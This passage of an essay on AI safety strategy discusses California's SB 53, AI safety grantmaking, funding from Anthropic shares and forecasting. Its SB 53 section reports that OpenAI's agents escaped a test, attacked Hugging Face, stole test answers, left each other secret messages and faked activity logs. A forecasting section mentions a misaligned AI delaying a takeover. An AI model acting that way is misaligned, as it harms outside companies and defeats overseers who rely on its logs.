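Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, officially sponsored the bill. The experts had favoured outside assessment, but the July bill required none, so the committee added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

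The politicians departed from the experts' advice on one point. The experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's size because small companies can build powerful models. To spare start-ups, the committee exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less, a figure Anthropic had suggested in its own proposal. Business groups later quoted the experts' warning in a letter asking for changes to the bill.

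In early September Wiener accepted thirteen changes to the bill (California Legislature, 2025), most of which narrowed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry.

| | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Company revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
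| Loss of control that a company must report | Any that causes death, injury or damage to property | Any that causes death or injury |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

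Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The business groups still objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month.

### What the law has required in 2026

California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. The advocacy group ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers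 and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of the reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena went through the law clause by clause and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Of the four kinds of reportable incident, three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

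The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI meant its test to provoke hacking, but not an escape followed by an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, was the hardest to meet.

Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it was at the hearing. They don't settle whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a condition that the summer 2025 version of the bill did not include.

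That version might also have covered the attack as a loss of control, since it included damage to property, including intangible property. OpenAI could still have disputed whether stealing test answers damages anything. A report would have added little, because the law requires little more than a date and a short description, and OpenAI had already published more than that. The narrow wording may matter more next time, if a company prefers to stay silent. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, so companies could withhold such an incident from all three states.

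A drafter could have found this gap in 2025 by inventing a dozen plausible accidents and checking which ones the text covered. A technical researcher would readily have thought of an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers. Fixing the text would still have taken someone with enough influence to keep the broader wording through September.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier, though an expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations go further and would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing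 throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown. Of the four experts who advised on them, two had worked in the White House and one had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

### Plans that no government will adopt

A safety measure that depends on a government has no effect until the government adopts it. Suppose one measure would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points but has a 1% chance of becoming law. Its expected benefit is 0.1 points. A weaker measure that would lower the chance by half a point, with a 60% chance of becoming law, has an expected benefit of 0.3 points, three times as much. People who know only the technical side will tend to overrate measures like the first.

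One writer on AI strategy argued in 2026 that many safety plans give government a leading role, through regulation or even nationalisation, without asking how the people in office are likely to behave. The writer thought the conflict between the US Department of War and Anthropic had raised serious doubts about such plans. If AI that matches people at most mental work is only a few years away, the Trump administration, Xi Jinping and the heads of a few companies will probably make the important decisions, so a plan has to give them reasons to carry it out.

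The best case for letting policy specialists set strategy is that they can spot legal and institutional problems that would make a plan fail. A researcher might propose that the state shut down any model that escapes its developer's control. A policy specialist would ask which agency has the authority, whether anyone there would understand the technical evidence, and how quickly a company could get a court to block the order. If the answers are bad, the plan fails even if the shutdown mechanism works.

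The argument is weaker if advanced AI is twenty years away, because most of today's leaders will be gone by then. The writer also thought the next few years were too unpredictable for a single plan and wanted the field to prepare several, including a method for verifying a treaty to pause AI, which would be vital in some futures and irrelevant in others. This is a large concession, because it means working on measures that no current government would adopt.

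Political feasibility is also very weak evidence that a measure reduces risk. In the example above, if the weaker measure would actually lower the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth of a point, it is the worse choice despite its better prospects. Knowing the legislature helps someone estimate the 60% chance of passage, but not the half-point reduction in risk. SB 53 became law, but the state then found that it didn't cover the most alarming AI incident of the following year.

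Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that a national leader should first rule out strategies that carry too much catastrophic and irreversible risk, and only then make trade-offs. The paper is about the conflict between a leader's duties to citizens and to everyone else, but the same order could apply to legislation, with policy specialists first deciding which measures would reduce the risk enough and then asking which of those could pass. There may be no measure that meets both conditions. The writer who criticised idealised governments believes that every feasible plan carries a significant risk of human extinction, so the task is to pick the least bad. Anyone who accepts that can't use Cibralic's limit as a strict filter, because it would rule out every feasible plan.

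Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a weak law makes a stronger one easier to pass. Newsom's office says the law was designed to be updated, and Singer and colleagues see it as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. California did move towards stronger rules about a year after the signing. But the governor's announcement cites the recent incidents as the reason, and they might have had the same effect without SB 53. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Nobody can check that either. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, say they don't regret opposing it.

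Judgements of feasibility can also become outdated quickly. Proposals for mandatory outside audits failed in California in 2024 and 2025, but by November 2026 the governor was promoting mandatory outside oversight. A policy specialist who had told the field in 2025 to stop working on audits would have been right about that year's legislature, but the state would have had less to draw on when the governor took up the idea.

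## Grantmakers: their skills and their claim to set strategy

In AI safety, philanthropic funders often pay for work on policies that no legislature wants yet, and their grantmakers decide whether to recommend each grant. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) is the fullest public account of the job. Julian Hazell spent two and a half years on the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, then left for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. He wrote partly to persuade more people to apply, which is a reason to discount his claims about the job's importance somewhat, but he also lists what he disliked about it.

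### From proposal to payment

In passive grantmaking, the funder judges proposals that arrive. Suppose a small team asks for $800,000 over two years to study how governments could detect violations of an AI treaty. A grantmaker reads the proposal and investigates whether the plan makes sense and whether the team is likely to carry it out. If so, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for senior staff, who have little time and usually know much less about the subject. Hazell thinks outsiders underrate this step. A grant that looks obvious to someone who has spent months in a field may look doubtful to the chief executive who has to approve it.

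The grantmaker can also change the proposal. The team might get more money for its technical work and less for conferences, or receive the second year's payment only if it meets milestones. The grantmaker might suggest hiring an engineer or ask for a more ambitious plan. Once senior staff approve, the funder handles the legal and administrative work and pays. The team may later ask for a renewal. Some renewals are quick, but grantmakers sometimes use them to review the team's plans again.

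### Finding a gap and a founder

Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how Coefficient does active grantmaking. Staff identify a gap in the field, look for a strong founder, and help that person start a new organisation quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Hazell's team, says there are dozens of projects that somebody ought to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

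This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for it, because they expect powerful AI soon and haven't received good applications for many of the gaps they see. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical team, does work that falls in between. He spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by publishing descriptions of research the team would fund or pitching research agendas to promising people.

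Active grantmaking is much closer to strategy than judging applications, which can be done by asking only whether each one is good enough. To recruit a founder, a grantmaker first has to decide, for example, that the world needs a company scorecard more than another research group in Brussels, and then persuade a capable person to spend several years working on it.

### What the job takes

Hazell looks first for people who notice important work that nobody is doing. He also looks for people who prefer breadth to depth, since a grantmaker needs some knowledge of many areas. Grantmakers have to judge both whether a plan sounds right and whether a person will succeed, and active grantmaking needs people who start things without instructions. They also have to write clearly enough for a senior colleague to see why they favour a grant. Hazell doesn't treat these as strict requirements, and says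 grantmakers come from all kinds of backgrounds.

The preference for breadth limits how deeply grantmakers know each area. Hazell says they may know one or two areas well but have to defer to others a fair amount elsewhere, and that anyone who wants to spend six months on a single research question should do something else. Some advocates also complain that few grantmakers have ever worked in advocacy. This reliance on others weakens the case for grantmakers replacing specialists as judges of strategy, because on many questions they are passing on what specialists told them.

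Grantmaking also has more personal drawbacks. Peers rarely find out who was behind a good grant. Applicants behave differently towards someone who controls money, and a few try to deceive grantmakers, although Hazell met less of this than he had expected. Funders sometimes refuse to support things that their own staff think are good. Hazell also disliked turning down good proposals only because nobody had time to evaluate them.

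### How much money each grantmaker directs

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide were working full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He had low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related positions. He expected funders to give more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Split among 30 to 60 people, $1 billion is about $17 million to $33 million each. Muehlhauser told applicants that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

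A digest of AI safety funders from the summer of 2026 gives a newer picture, although many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
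| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | At least $50 million | 8 |

These add up to about $1.8 billion and 109 staff, or $16 million per staff member. The staff figures probably include people who don't investigate grants. With Hazell's narrower count from March, the same money comes to between $30 million and $59 million per person, though that is too high if funders have hired since. Some of the money also appears twice, because funders give to one another. Even so, grantmakers clearly direct far more money per person than they did a year ago. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the extreme case, with $125 million for each of its two AI safety staff.

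### Why grantmakers might judge the field best

A grantmaker with a broad remit has to compare options as different as interpretability and lobbying, because money for one project is no longer available for another. An interpretability researcher can go a whole career without having to make that comparison. Grantmakers also talk to researchers, founders and policy specialists every week, so they may hear that three groups are planning the same project, or that two organisations need the same kind of engineer.

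Grantmakers also have information that other people lack. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has seen what they did or didn't achieve, and receives private information about grantees and their results. A group may well tell a funder about a failed project that it would never write about publicly. Grantmakers probably know better than anyone else in the field which organisations deliver what they promise.

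Outsiders can't check this. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows about are too sensitive to describe, and jokes that readers will have to trust him. Grantees also have a reason to give a flattering account to the person who decides whether to renew their grant. A funder can mostly observe whether an organisation hired good people, finished its work and influenced somebody. That is more feedback than most strategists get, but it doesn't show whether the work made a catastrophe less likely.

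Grantmakers' view of the whole field is also incomplete. Hazell says that even after a decade of grantmaking, few people at a funder had examined some important areas, and that a week's shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities. Mendel has described Coefficient's strategy for technical grants as underdeveloped. Both were trying to attract applicants, which gave them a reason to emphasize how much important work remained. Still, if a new employee can improve the largest funder's strategy within weeks, other people shouldn't treat that strategy as settled expert opinion.

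### Does the field need more grantmakers?

Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The growth of Coefficient's technical team is some evidence for this. The team tripled its headcount in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same, though it was judging its own grants.

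The blogger Scott Alexander found the argument hard to reconcile with what he saw. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Alexander sometimes works for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in people for a month or two to recommend grants. Their recommendations direct millions of dollars, often on the common-sense grounds that an organisation seems good and short of money. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works. If it doesn't, he thought the fund might be doing harm, and he wanted to know so that he could stop supporting it.

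Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may be trying to rely less on Coefficient, and other money is scarcer. It may have useful ways to spend more money that fall below Coefficient's bar. Its needs may have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months. Or its request may be waiting in a queue. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had already funded nearly all of Alexander's five, mostly within the past year.

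Only some of these reasons support hiring more grantmakers. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reassessment, but they wouldn't help an organisation that wants money from somebody else or make a weak project good enough to fund. METR's $71 million in commitments suggests that Alexander was right about at least one of the five organisations he said could use a lot more money. A reader proposed that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. Confidentiality might prevent this, but otherwise it seems like an easy way to improve both funders' decisions.

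Muehlhauser also answered that the new staff would mostly do different work from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, as far as he knew, almost entirely responded to applications. He expected that probably more than half of the added staff time, at least on his team, would go into strategy and active grantmaking.

Another commenter calculated that, with about 50 grantmakers in a field of roughly 1,400 people, each grantmaker had about 28 workers to fund. If an average organisation has ten staff, that is roughly three organisations per grantmaker, which does not sound like an impossible workload. And many of the 1,400 need no grant because they work for companies or governments.

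A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio measured the wrong thing. Much of the job is bringing new people into the field, the grantmaker argued, so it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could do safety work if funded. The commenter wasn't convinced, because almost anyone might count as a potential worker, and at some ratio, such as one to one, everybody would agree that some grantmakers should do safety work themselves. That seems right, but 28 to one is far from one to one, and we can't tell from the ratio whether the next grantmaker would be more useful than the next researcher.

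A third reader came closer to settling the question by considering the supply of strong applicants. If money and strong applicants are both plentiful, a funder can lower its bar and pay out faster. If money is plentiful but strong applicants are few, having more people read applications won't achieve much, and the case for hiring depends on whether active grantmaking works. The reader thought the field was in the second position and had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in active grantmaking. Someone who had started organisations added that founding one yourself is usually more effective than getting other people to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision or find a talented person who isn't already busy.

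Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, including with founders from outside Coefficient's own networks, but his post didn't include results that others could examine. Coefficient would make a much better case by listing the organisations it has started this way, including those that failed, and how much staff time each took.

The hiring round annoyed people. Coefficient extended the deadline because it had too few applications, then told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500. Several readers concluded that the shortage was imaginary. Muehlhauser had already explained that Coefficient often ends a round with too few people above its bar, and that it keeps the bar high partly because managers' time is scarce. Readers replied that it could hire more managers or accept slightly weaker grantmakers. The number of applications doesn't show how many applicants would have been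 good at the job. But if one missing hire leaves $30 million unspent for a year, Coefficient should be willing to hire fairly mediocre grantmakers, unless bad grants can do serious harm.

### Two grants that people cite

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, likes to cite a $250,000 grant from 2019. It went to a side project, run by some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and accepting 4 to 7% of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

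On any ordinary measure this was a very good use of $250,000, even after allowing for larger grants later. MATS's own contribution is hard to estimate, because it admits a small share of applicants and the people it admits might have found safety jobs anyway. Others doubt whether training so many researchers is good at all. One critic, writing about future donations from Anthropic's shareholders and not about MATS, fears that a lot of new money for technical safety research would produce researchers who work in or alongside AI companies, reassure the public and never challenge the companies. Berger counts alumni on company safety teams as a sign of success, so the two would probably disagree about this grant even if they agreed on the facts.

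The other famous grant, 120 times as large, was for OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), as Coefficient was then called, recommended giving it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, in an announcement on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, more than from anything OpenAI would do with the money.

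Ben Hoffman objected within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Critics also point to personal ties, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

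Defenders of the grant say critics exaggerate its effects. They argue that it didn't bring OpenAI into existence, since by one account Sam Altman would have been happy to go ahead without Open Philanthropy. They also say Karnofsky used his board seat to press OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though they concede that a board member's influence is hard to establish.

The first defence rebuts the charge that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but it fits Hoffman's argument, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it is that OpenAI valued the endorsement instead. The defence also doesn't address what else $30 million could have done in 2017, when the field was tiny. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted a public account of what went wrong. Given what OpenAI became, an early seat on its board could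 have been worth far more than $30 million, but there is little public evidence that it was.

Two grants are a poor test of judgement, particularly when the funder picked one and its critics picked the other. Berger himself says that many of Coefficient's best grantees didn't look important at the start, which makes it hard to tell whether the funder had foresight or simply made a lot of small grants. A fair test would take perhaps fifty grants at random from the same years and compare what the grantmakers wrote beforehand with what happened. But the OpenAI grant does matter for the argument about hiring standards. An investor who backs a bad company loses money, while a safety funder who backs the wrong company may also help to speed up what it fears. That is a reason to keep a high bar for large grants to AI developers, but a much weaker reason to leave a $50,000 research proposal in a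 queue.

### Dependence on one funder

Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. In the figures above, Coefficient's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026 because other funders are growing faster, although Coefficient's own AI grants have more than doubled. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put Coefficient's giving to all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient now expects to spend on AI alone.

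A funder this large can end a line of work by withdrawing its support. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on the moral status of digital minds, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coefficient has also closed its Forecasting Fund. Each decision may have been sensible, but if Coefficient is wrong about one of these areas, few other funders can keep the work going long enough to reveal the mistake.

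Outside scrutiny of AI companies also depends on this money. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company called in two main outside groups. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and still funds (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This is evidence that Coefficient picked a useful grantee and that the field would have been less prepared otherwise.

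Coefficient agrees that the concentration is a problem and has publicly asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. It now advises other donors, who supplied more than $200 million of its 2025 giving, according to Tuna's interview with Stanford PACS. These donors make Coefficient less dependent on Good Ventures, but they add little independent judgement if they follow the recommendations of Coefficient's staff.

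Several smaller funders choose grants differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of temporary recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, though it is reorganising and warns of delays. Manifund uses regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to individuals who choose grants on their own judgement. It publishes everything and can decide within days. Together these three give roughly $40 million a year, about 4% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

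Small grants are awkward for a large funder because legal and administrative costs depend much more on the number of grants than on their size. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) proposed a public database of projects that need money, starting with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Reviewers would publish their reasons, and those who reviewed well could build a record and go on to manage budgets of their own. This would provide some of the missing evidence about grantmakers' judgement. Brooks acknowledged that public reviews could turn into popularity contests or harm the people they criticise. Reviewers who can see each other's opinions may also converge, which would defeat much of the purpose.

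### Money from Anthropic shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) describes three sources of charitable money that could follow. The values below use the closing price on 23 November.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
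| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Lock-up of up to a year for most shares |

The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and all three amounts change with the share price. The combined estimate for the first two fell by $12 billion within days of the listing. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional non-profits and help for workers who lose out to AI as possible uses of the company's fund. It rules out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving.

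The employees' money is more likely to reach the field, because many of them come from it. If a tenth of that $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $700 million a year, more than two-thirds of Coefficient's expected AI spending in 2026. Some of it may arrive slowly, because donors can leave money in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that don't have to pay out each year. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Berger doesn't expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant" in distributing the new wealth.

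Donations from Anthropic's employees would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures but would tie it to Anthropic, and some of the recipients would be judging Anthropic's safety. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, led the development of the company's February 2026 safety policy. Under the policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports Karnofsky's observation that the company's employees could be a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient is its main funder, so journalism about the problem also relies on the same few donors.

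Organisations have different rules about taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that its ban on money from AI companies also covers their executives and anyone METR works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is usually stricter than this in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

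Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused groups that warn about AI of having the backing of Anthropic's allies. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, says that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and refuses to fund her group for that reason. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes the personal motive, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Coefficient could also have turned PauseAI US down because it disagrees with the group's strategy, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reason.

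So far, the prospect of money hasn't kept critics quiet. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had signed a statement condemning the company. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that other prominent safety researchers had openly broken with Anthropic before the listing, and that a former employee spoke at a protest outside its offices. This is good evidence against the crude claim that Anthropic has bought the field. But most of the money hasn't arrived, and it could change the field without silencing anyone. Donors who work at Anthropic will tend to find technical research and careful evaluations more persuasive than campaigns to shut their employer down. After a few years, research and evaluation organisations could have hundreds of staff and the campaign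 groups only a handful, even if every donor gave sincerely.

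## Forecasters: their skills and the dispute over their usefulness

Every grant depends on a prediction about what the recipient will achieve. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often write these predictions down as probabilities and use the results to test their judgement. Forecasters spend most of their time making predictions of this kind, and anyone can compare their past numbers with what happened. Researchers, policy specialists and grantmakers rarely have such a record, and they disagree about whether forecasters' numbers lead to better decisions.

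### Four kinds of forecasting work

Judgemental forecasters put probabilities on questions that statistics alone can't answer. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for forecasting projects gives the example of nuclear war, for which there is no data set like the decades of measurements weather forecasters use. Many judgemental forecasters compete in tournaments on sites such as Metaculus. The most accurate are known as superforecasters, a name they earned mostly by forecasting short-run world events.

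Forecasting suits people who look up how often similar things have happened, read the exact wording of a question and change their minds by the right amount when news arrives. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. Futures traders shifted sharply towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their predictions and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had an incentive to pick a flattering example.

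Other forecasters run expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks how specialists' expectations of AI change over time. The people who run a panel need to write questions that every expert will read the same way, recruit experts whose views matter and persuade them to keep answering, but they don't need to be good at making predictions themselves.

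Epoch AI and METR measure trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This work takes engineers and statisticians because, although extending a trend line is easy, it is hard to build a measurement that still works after the models have improved tenfold.

The AI Futures Project writes scenarios, which are detailed stories about how AI development could go. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's Eli Lifland discussed the scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), covering the growth of computing power, how many companies would be in the race, what a misaligned AI would do and why it might wait before taking over. A scenario writer has to make these assumptions consistent and write well enough that busy people finish reading.

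A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so nobody can score it as a whole. The AI Futures Project therefore also publishes numerical forecasts from a model of AI progress, which it plans to update every quarter. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is partly policy work, since it proposes slowing research so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) doesn't arrive until 2040.

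### How to score a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as saying 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

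A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another person might sort the same events into two equal groups, give each event in one group a 10% chance and each event in the other 50%, and be right about both rates. That person is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.17, because they separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

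Forecasters can use this to argue for a larger say in strategy. A plan for AI safety contains many predictions, such as when AI will automate research or whether a treaty would hold, and forecasters are the only people whose predictions are routinely scored. Nanda's complaint that nothing corrects a researcher's bad strategic views applies least to them.

Forecasters' accuracy scores come mainly from questions that resolve within months. A forecast about 2040 can't be scored for fourteen years. Scores are also a very weak measure of how well someone forecasts rare disasters. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1% and another at 10%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, both close to a perfect 0. Yet a government that believed the second person should spend far more on prevention than one that believed the first. Scoring also gives no credit for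 noticing which questions matter, which is a large part of strategy.

### What six weeks of delay buys

Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

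The day after Amodei announced the delay, the AI Futures Project published an estimate that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The project thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

The figure is so small because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents keep looking for better methods with the models they already have. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If it would have made research 5% faster, getting it six weeks late would set them back by 5% of 42 days, or about two days. The project's model is much more complicated, but this calculation shows how a long delay to one training run can have a small effect on research overall.

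Amodei also proposed a policy that would have more effect with less waiting. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors, and he committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. Lifland expects that even the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more than the next one will.

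Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, finding that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. But they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement shows only that the calculation is repeatable. The model's results also depend heavily on its assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted it so that AI takes longer to learn how to tell whether a good test result will hold up in real use. This change moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

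The two-to-three-day estimate of the delay can still be useful even if the forecast date is off by 20 months, because the delay is the difference between two runs of the forecasting model that share almost all their assumptions, so many of the errors cancel. The estimate depends mostly on how much the next AI model would speed up research. That uncertainty means it could easily be several times too low, but even then the delay would be a couple of weeks at most.

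Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A six-week delay may cost Anthropic a lot commercially, and it gives the company's security team six more weeks before there are any new weights to steal. The forecast shows that anybody who wants to gain time should prefer waiting periods or something stronger, but it doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. Lifland wants something stronger, a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement, so a small number suits his argument. The forecast also came out after Anthropic had decided on the delay, although legislators considering Amodei's proposals could still use it.

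### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

Marcus Abramovitch argued in 2026 that donors should stop treating forecasting as a major cause. He estimated that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had spent nearly $100 million on it, and that people had put in thousands of person-years of work. The money went to the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus, Good Judgment, the prediction site Manifold and a programming language for estimates. In other causes, Abramovitch could point to hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed, but he knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision.

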